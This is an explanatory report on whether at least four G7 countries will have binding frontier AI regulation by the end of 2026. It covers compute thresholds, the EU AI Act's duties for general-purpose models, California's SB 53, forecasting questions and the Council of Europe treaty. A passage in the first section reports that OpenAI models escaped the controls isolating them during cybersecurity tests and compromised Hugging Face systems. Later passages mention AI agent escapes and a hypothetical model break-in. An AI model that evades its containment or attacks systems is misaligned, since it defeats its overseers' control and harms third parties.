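# Will at least four G7 countries have binding frontier AI regulation by the end of 2026?

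## What is a frontier model, and how do G7 countries make law about one?

Frontier AI regulation places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These duties apply however others later use the model, whereas a larger body of AI law covers how banks, hospitals and employers use AI. Whether at least four G7 countries will have binding frontier AI rules by 31 December 2026 depends on what their legislatures have done and on what counts as a frontier model, a law and a G7 country.

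### The seven countries and the European Union

The leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan meet each year as the Group of Seven (G7). The European Union also attends, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) lists its representatives as the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The EU is not one of the seven, though people sometimes call it the eighth member.

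The usual count of G7 members includes only countries. If the EU were also counted, alongside France, Germany and Italy, a single EU law would be enough to reach four.

The G7 cannot legislate. It is an informal grouping with no permanent secretariat or legal status (Malay Mail, 2026). Its leaders can endorse a text on AI, but binding rules have to come from each country's own law or, for France, Germany and Italy, from the EU.

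### Why laws count computation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition is hard to write into law because the best model of 2023 would be unremarkable in 2026. A developer also needs to know before releasing a model whether the law covers it, and at that point nobody has fully measured what the model can do.

Legislators have therefore mostly used training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

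The case for using training compute as a stand-in rests on what researchers call scaling laws. As training compute rises, a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a fairly smooth curve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds some practical reasons. Developers can estimate compute while planning a training run. Outsiders can in principle check it from records of hardware use, without seeing the model's design. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly spares small firms.

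For a common type of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a short estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes in training. The six is roughly the number of operations training uses per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

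Suppose Model A has a trillion parameters (10^12) and is trained on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10^13). Its training takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is thirty times the EU threshold and three times California's. Model B, with half a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens, takes roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU threshold but only half of California's. In France, the EU Act would therefore presume Model B to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, while California law would not count it as a frontier model.

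A developer can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. In one worked example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 50% of it. At that rate, Model A would use 100,000 H100s for about 70 days.

The Commission counts fine-tuning after the main training run toward the total, along with the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one, so a distilled model may be more capable than one would expect from its total. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which would not move Model A or Model B across either threshold.

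### What the number misses

Compute does not measure danger, and defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that compute figures should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) presents the threshold as a way to pre-select models for a closer look through capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Some mistakes are tolerable when the threshold is used this way. The EU Act also partly addresses the worse kind of mistake, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because the Commission may designate such a model itself.

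Keeping the threshold up to date is harder. Erben and colleagues point out that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also note that techniques applied after the main training run, and extra computation while a model works on an answer, have weakened the link between training compute and capability. But regulators can examine only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. On balance, the study recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

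The same study estimates that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, compute would grow from the EU threshold to California's in about a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

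This matters less to a count of countries than it might seem, though, because a threshold that has become too low still covers the largest training runs, along with many models that nobody would now call frontier.

### From proposal to enforcement

A proposed law is not binding until it is enacted. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the text. In the United States, both houses of Congress pass the same bill, and then the president signs it or two thirds of each house override a veto. In Britain and Canada, both chambers pass a bill, which then receives royal assent, now a formality. In Japan, the Diet passes a law and the Emperor promulgates it.

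A law's duties may begin long after it is enacted, at a point called commencement. A statute can set its own commencement date or let ministers choose one, and it binds no developer until then. Enforcement can start even later. The EU AI Act and SB 53 show how far apart these stages can be. The EU dates below come from the Commission's guidelines and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. The dates of SB 53's passage come from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative tracker.

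| Stage | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 2021 | 7 January 2025 |
| Passage | First half of 2024 | Senate 28 May 2025, Assembly 12 September 2025 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 (publication 12 July) | 29 September 2025 |
| Commencement | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Enforcement | Fines from 2 August 2026 | Civil penalties from commencement |

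The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, so the first draft of a bill does not reliably show what the final law will require of developers.

The EU's AI Act officially "entered into force" on 1 August 2024, but developers of general-purpose models did not have to comply with any of the duties in its chapter on those models until 2 August 2025. For a developer, a duty is in force from the day it must comply, so these duties have been in force since the later date. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year after that. It said explicitly that the duties still applied in the meantime, and it expected developers with a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks.

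Legislatures can also change a starting date after setting it. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had adopted it by the end of June 2026. The amendments postponed many duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. They did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

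Seven months from proposal to adoption is quick, and that was for changes to an existing law. SB 53 took nearly nine months. A bill still awaiting a vote on 4 December 2026 had 27 days left in the year.

### Statutes, orders, rules and pledges

A statute is the most durable instrument because only a later statute or a court ruling can remove it. An executive order is the US president's instruction to the federal government. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. This has happened once with AI regulation. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a defence production statute to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

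Regulators also make rules, which bind companies if a statute gives the regulator the power to issue them. Guidance has less legal force. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, for example, state that they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

A voluntary pledge creates no comparable duty. A company that breaks one may be embarrassed, and perhaps face a claim that it misled its customers, but no authority can order it to carry out the safety tests it promised.

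G7 governments began with pledges. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had committed to test their models before release and share information about risks. That October the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the Hiroshima Process that Japan had started during its G7 presidency. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the United Kingdom co-hosted, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

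The pledges were useful drafts for legislation. SB 53 made something close to the Seoul promise mandatory by requiring large developers to implement and publish such a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Governments still use voluntary agreements, however. In September 2026, six technology chiefs signed an accord with President Trump whose measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, are largely voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

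By then, events had increased the demand for law. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the company's own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. The attack dominated a US Senate hearing on 30 September. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman asked there why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarised remarks in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also pointed to the summer's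 escapes by AI agents when she argued for an international agreement.

### Why the answer turns on a fourth country

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national statute. Its duties for developers of the largest models are already in force in France, Germany and Italy. If each country counts separately, three of the seven G7 countries have binding frontier AI regulation.

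The fourth country has to be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan. All four are outside the EU, so further EU law cannot raise the count. An American developer must obey the AI Act when it places a model on the European market, but that does not give the United States a rule of its own. As of 4 December 2026, American states had passed frontier AI laws but Congress had not, and proposals in the other three countries were at different stages.

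## Which tests decide whether a rule counts?

People who agree on the facts about AI law in the G7 could still disagree about whether four members have binding frontier AI regulation. Some might count a statute once the legislature passes it, and others only once developers have to obey it. They might also disagree about a law that makes developers publish a safety policy but lets them decide what goes into it.

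NAIAC (2023), the committee that advises the White House on AI, uses "regulation" only for rules that executive agencies issue under powers delegated by Congress, and calls an act of Congress "legislation". Under that definition, a federal statute on frontier models would not count as regulation. The everyday meaning, which covers both statutes and agency rules, makes more sense for the G7 question.

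Six other choices matter more. Each has a strict and a loose form, and any combination is possible, so the claim has 2^6 = 64 readings.

### Six choices

The most important test is legal force. The strict version counts a rule only if a public authority or court can enforce it against a developer that never agreed to it. The loose version also counts a public commitment if companies generally keep it. The loose version has some merit. The law firm Arnold & Porter, writing about the White House accord of September 2026 in *What's In A Name* (2026), pointed out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. But "binding" has to exclude something, most obviously a promise that a company can take back.

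Frontier rules differ from other AI law in what they target. Under a strict test, a rule counts only if it places duties on developers because of how capable their models are or how much computation went into them. Such a rule can also cover some smaller models, as long as the duty depends on the model's capability or scale and not on how somebody uses it. A loose test would accept any law about AI products, including one on AI in recruitment, which would make the word "frontier" redundant. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) put the number of AI-related bills in American state legislatures at more than 1,800 by July 2026, and the state laws it listed cover recruitment, chatbots and deepfakes, among other things.

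People also disagree about what a law must require of developers to count. A strict test requires safety duties, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or limiting the risks that the tests reveal, while a looser one accepts disclosure. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives a practical reason to take disclosure seriously. It reports a low perceived likelihood of comprehensive US federal measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years, but suggests that well-structured disclosure programmes could help sooner. However, a developer could satisfy a bare duty to publish its safety policy with one sentence saying that it has none. A duty to report serious incidents is more demanding, because the developer must report what happened and the authority learns something it can act on.

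On timing, a law meets the loose form of the test if it is enacted by 31 December 2026, and the strict form only if developers must already obey it on that day. Enactment is the main political decision, and companies often start preparing then. But legislatures sometimes change their minds before a duty begins, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. Courts can also block a law. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) invited forecasts on whether a judge would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53, its frontier AI law. Under the strict form, a law would not count if a court order was suspending it on 31 December, even though it remained on the statute book.

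Another test is which level of government made the law. Under the strictest version, only a law made by the country's own national legislature counts, which would exclude EU law even where developers must obey it exactly as they obey a national statute. Under the loosest, a law made by a single state or province is enough. A middle version counts any law that applies throughout the country, whichever legislature made it. This seems closest to what people mean when they say that a country "has" a law. However, it excludes a state law that happens to bind most of the companies that matter, which is the main reason someone might prefer the loosest version for a federal country.

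The last choice is whether a rule counts as soon as an authority has the power to enforce it, or only after the authority has punished a breach. The stricter test guards against counting laws that exist only on paper, but it works badly for new laws. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and an investigation can easily take longer than the months left in the year. An absence of fines is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the authority isn't enforcing the law or that everyone is complying.

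### How forecasters drew the lines

Forecasting sites have to choose their tests in advance because someone must eventually resolve each question as yes or no. Two questions about the United States show that careful people can choose very different tests.

The forecasting site Metaculus included *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* in a 2026 contest with questions suggested by readers of a blog (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, 2026). The answer is yes if the federal government introduces at least one new "AI safety requirement" for a private developer or deployer during 2026. The requirement must aim to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse. Mandatory risk assessments, incident reporting and limits on deployment can qualify, but only if they apply because of a model's general capability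 or because it is a general-purpose model. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, uses the same criteria in its copy of the question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*.

The other question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme of the American research organisation RAND. It covered the period before 1 January 2026. A yes required Congress to enact a law that explicitly covered AI, created binding requirements and went beyond general technology regulation.

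| | Metaculus | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible instruments | Federal statute or executive order | Federal statute only |
| Target | Models, on the basis of general capability or general-purpose status | Any AI system, its development or its use |
| Sufficient content | A requirement intended to prevent material harm | For example, safety or transparency standards, banned uses, or compliance mechanisms with enforcement authority |
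| Main exclusions | Privacy, copyright and federal procurement; rules for a specific application, audience or type of content | Executive orders, agency rules under existing law, non-binding guidelines, general technology laws, funding, study committees, bare definitions |
| Forecast | 21% from 820 forecasters (26 July 2026) | 1% when the question closed |
| Outcome | Open until the end of 2026 | No |

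The Metaculus and RAND questions exclude different kinds of rules. President Biden's 2023 order, with its reporting duty, would probably have met the Metaculus criteria if he had signed it in 2026, but RAND's criteria would have excluded it as an executive order. A federal statute banning AI from hiring decisions would have met RAND's criteria, but it would fail the Metaculus criteria because it concerns only one application.

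Something close to this second case arose when President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, well within RAND's period. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* describes it as the first federal statute specifically targeting AI-generated content. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them. RAND nevertheless resolved its question as "no". It had explained in its background note that the bill dealt with the publication of content and did not directly regulate AI systems or their development. RAND also reserved the right to settle unforeseen cases by the "spirit" of substantive regulation, so its long list of criteria still left some room for judgement.

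The Metaculus question came to depend on legal force. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an early draft of a White House order on frontier models proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A requirement like that, tied to general capability, would have been a strong candidate for a yes. The order that the president signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Metaculus listed the "watered down EO" among the factors lowering the probability. An executive order about frontier models can therefore pass the target test without requiring anything of developers.

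RAND's 1% and Metaculus's 21% are forecasts of different events, made with different amounts of time left, so the gap between them doesn't measure a rise in the chance of American AI regulation. RAND's 1% dates from the close of its question, when Congress had almost no time left. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* indicates that the crowd's estimate was roughly 4% in May 2025, with eight months to go. The Metaculus forecasters had five months left in July 2026, and a president could bring about the event they were forecasting without Congress. Their figure also predates the autumn's White House announcements.

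Both questions cover only the federal government, so a state law cannot produce a yes. That tells us little about whether a state law can count for "the United States" in this report's question, which is broader. Both also require only enactment. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is stricter and counts a law only from the year it comes into force.

The Metaculus wording would also be unsuitable for the G7 question because it requires a new measure in 2026. The G7 question is about which countries have binding regulation at the end of that year, so a law from 2024 counts as much as a newer one.

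### Instruments that come close

When it is unclear whether an instrument is binding, a useful check is to ask what legal duty a developer would still have if it refused to sign or cooperate.

Some statutes have a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, such as the EU's code for general-purpose models. The code fails the test of legal force, so it doesn't count as a separate binding rule. The statute can still pass, because developers that refuse to sign the code must obey the statute and demonstrate compliance some other way.

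Government testing agreements are different because they place no obligations on companies that decline to sign. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models still unreleased, and that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is deep access, perhaps deeper than many regulators would get under a statute. But NIST itself describes the resulting product improvements as "voluntary", and even if a court would enforce some of the terms as a contract, it would do so only against companies that had chosen to accept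 them.

The hardest case is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, calls it the first "international legally binding treaty" on keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If that description were enough, the whole G7 might seem to qualify. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists the United Kingdom and the United States as signing on the opening day, and Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025. It does not list France, Germany and Italy separately, but the EU has signed.

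A signature of this kind does not make a country a party to the treaty until the country ratifies it. As of 23 October 2026, the EU was the only signatory that had ratified, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. Even if all the missing ratifications had arrived on 24 October, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it cannot be in force on 31 December 2026.

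The other problem is that the convention binds governments, and more time would not solve it. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to the convention's principles. A party can either apply the principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. The draft EU decision on EU Monitor provides for implementation "exclusively through" the Act and other existing EU law, so the EU's ratification does not change the duties of a developer in Paris.

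Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the drafting history and concludes that the drafters decided to regulate private actors "only indirectly", which reduced the protection the treaty offers. An earlier feasibility study had led to the choice of a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion. It gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

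The convention would also have trouble meeting the target test, because it has no category for the most capable models and covers any AI system whose use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It generally leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, except for testing that could itself interfere with those values. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. These are large gaps, because much of the concern about frontier models is about what happens before release. A statute that a country passed to carry out the convention might well count, but it would have to pass the tests itself.

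### A main rule

Under the best single rule, a country counts if, on 31 December 2026, law in force throughout its territory requires frontier developers to assess or limit severe risks from their models, or to report serious safety incidents to a public authority. The duty must apply because of a model's capability or scale, and an authority or court must be able to enforce it without the developer's consent.

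| Test | Strict form | Loose form | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Enforceable without consent | Public commitments count | Strict |
| Target | Developers of highly capable models | Any AI product or use | Strict |
| Content | Duties to test for and limit risks | Any disclosure | Risk duties or incident reporting; publication alone is not enough |
| Timing | In force | Enacted | Strict |
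| Level of government | National legislature only | Any legislature, including a state's | Any law that applies throughout the country |
| Enforcement | Powers already used | Powers exist | Loose |

Suppose a country passes a law on 20 December 2026 that requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to report serious incidents from July 2027. The law fails only the timing test. It makes sense to leave that country out of the main count but list its law separately as enacted, so that readers don't mistake a delay of a few months for a failure to legislate. The same applies to a state law that fails only the test on level of government.

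Any type of instrument, including an executive order or agency rule, can count if it imposes an enforceable duty. RAND excludes executive orders, which makes sense for a question about what Congress will do, but the source of the power matters less when the question is what developers must do. Biden's order imposed both testing and reporting requirements, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, so it could have counted until Trump revoked it. Because the rule checks the law on a fixed date, it doesn't need a separate provision for orders that are later revoked.

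The strongest objection is that the main rule doesn't measure how much a country does to prevent a disaster. One country might have a statute that only requires incidents to be reported, which a tiny office has never enforced. Its neighbour might have no statute, but a government that tests every major model before release and developers who fix most of the faults it finds. The rule would count only the first country, although the second may be doing far more to prevent a disaster. The example seems plausible given CAISI's 40 evaluations.

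This is a good objection to treating the count as a measure of safety. It is a weaker objection to the rule, because an arrangement that depends on consent can change whenever one side wants it to. For example, CAISI first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Voluntary arrangements offer least when a developer would rather not cooperate, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a better model, and binding law matters most in those cases.

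Counting any agreement that changes developers' behavior would also be very hard to do consistently. One would need to know how developers would have behaved without the agreement, and two careful people could easily reach different answers from the same evidence. A voluntary promise doesn't count merely because a court may later consider it when deciding whether a company acted reasonably. Courts in all seven countries can already order companies to pay for harm caused by carelessness with any product, so by that standard all seven would have counted before anyone trained a frontier model.

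## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

Chapter V of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep certain records and publish some information. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These extra duties matter most in counting the G7 countries that have binding frontier AI regulation.

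The Act places its duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. These companies can be based anywhere, because Article 2 covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a company in California trains Model A with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a company in Paris trains Model B with about 5 × 10^25. Both companies want European customers, and the Paris company plans to release Model B as open source, so anyone can download and modify it.

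### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act puts a model in its top category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", if the model has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Article 51*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act, gives this rule as worded on 27 July 2026. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

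A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, so the developers of Model A and Model B must both notify the Commission. Article 52 gives them two weeks from when the model passes the threshold, or from when they know it will. On 100,000 H100 chips, Model A would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of its 70-day training run. But its developer would calculate the total compute before reserving that many chips, so the two weeks would probably start before training did.

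A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer of Model B might have a case if much larger models were already on sale and Model B scored far below them on standard tests. Model A's developer would find this harder to argue. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the category.

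The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

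The main reply to the objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk is that rebuttal and designation let evidence about capability move a model into or out of the category. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, called 10^25 an initial threshold that the Commission might update. It noted that training a model at that threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

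The reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on the Commission using these powers. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, and it can't designate a dangerous small model until someone notices it. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the presumption would still cover Model A but no longer Model B, so the count of G7 countries would not change.

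### Duties on every general-purpose model

Article 53 applies to both models and to many much smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough indication that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

The developer of such a model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to the Commission, as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting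 AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the company's documents and deals with the AI Office.

Open-source developers normally don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so if Model B stays in that category, the company in Paris has the same duties as the company in California, even though it gives its model away.

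Article 53 alone would not satisfy the main rule, because a developer could comply with it fully without considering whether its model might help someone attack a power grid.

### The added duties for systemic risk

Article 55, which *GPAI models* excerpts, requires the developer to evaluate its model using methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development, release and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names some of these risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

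The developer must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and say what they might do to correct the problem. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list hacking separately. If a model broke into a company's servers and only looked around, its developer could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

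Article 55 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the Act sets no numerical limit on the risk a model may pose. Developers therefore have to decide how much testing is enough, and the Commission can disagree afterwards.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes into much more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53. Its safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk.

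A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks. The framework has to cover at least biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually by what a model can do, and decides in advance how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. One tier might cover models that can give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a known pathogen.

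The company then evaluates the model, with lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. It should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model, until the risks are acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It must keep this report up to date, revising it at least every six months for its most capable models.

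The weakest part of the chapter is that the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, so it could write a lenient framework and follow it perfectly. But the AI Office receives the framework and the model report, so the developer at least has to defend its choices to a regulator that can ask for more.

The chapter is more precise about incidents. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

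| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose Model A breaks into a hospital supplier's network on 1 March without disrupting any care, and the developer finds out on 3 March. If the developer has signed the chapter, its first report is due by 8 March. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Because the Code explicitly lists cybersecurity breaches, a signatory would find it hard to argue that the break-in was not reportable.

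Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

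Article 55(2), quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers that sign a code of practice rely on it to show that they comply until the EU has a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that supports a law. Developers that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Article 55(2) does not extend this presumption to codes of practice, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

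A developer that does not sign a code of practice must instead "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission has warned that these companies may get more requests for information, because it knows less about what they are doing. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did.

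### When the duties began, and what the Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers had little time to study the details, because the Code came out on 10 July and the Commission adopted its guidelines only on 18 July (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). This may be one reason the extra year before enforcement was useful.

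The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111, a developer that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it compliant. If the company in Paris had released Model B in May 2025, it could still be preparing its documents on 31 December 2026, but if it had released the model in September 2025, the duties would have applied immediately. By the end of 2026, every model still covered by this extension will have been on the market for almost 17 months or longer, so the extension will cover few models near the frontier.

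The Digital Omnibus kept all three dates and, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, did not suspend any duty that already applied. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 51 still has its 2024 wording.

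Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay for high-risk AI as 16 months for uses listed in the Act and 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

If anything, the Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, which regulates frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the Office's expanded enforcement role among the main changes. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office now supervises products built by the same company as the underlying model. If the California company sells a chatbot based on Model A, the Office can examine both the model and the chatbot, rather than leaving the chatbot to a national authority.

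### What the Commission can do

An investigation would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents a developer must keep and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

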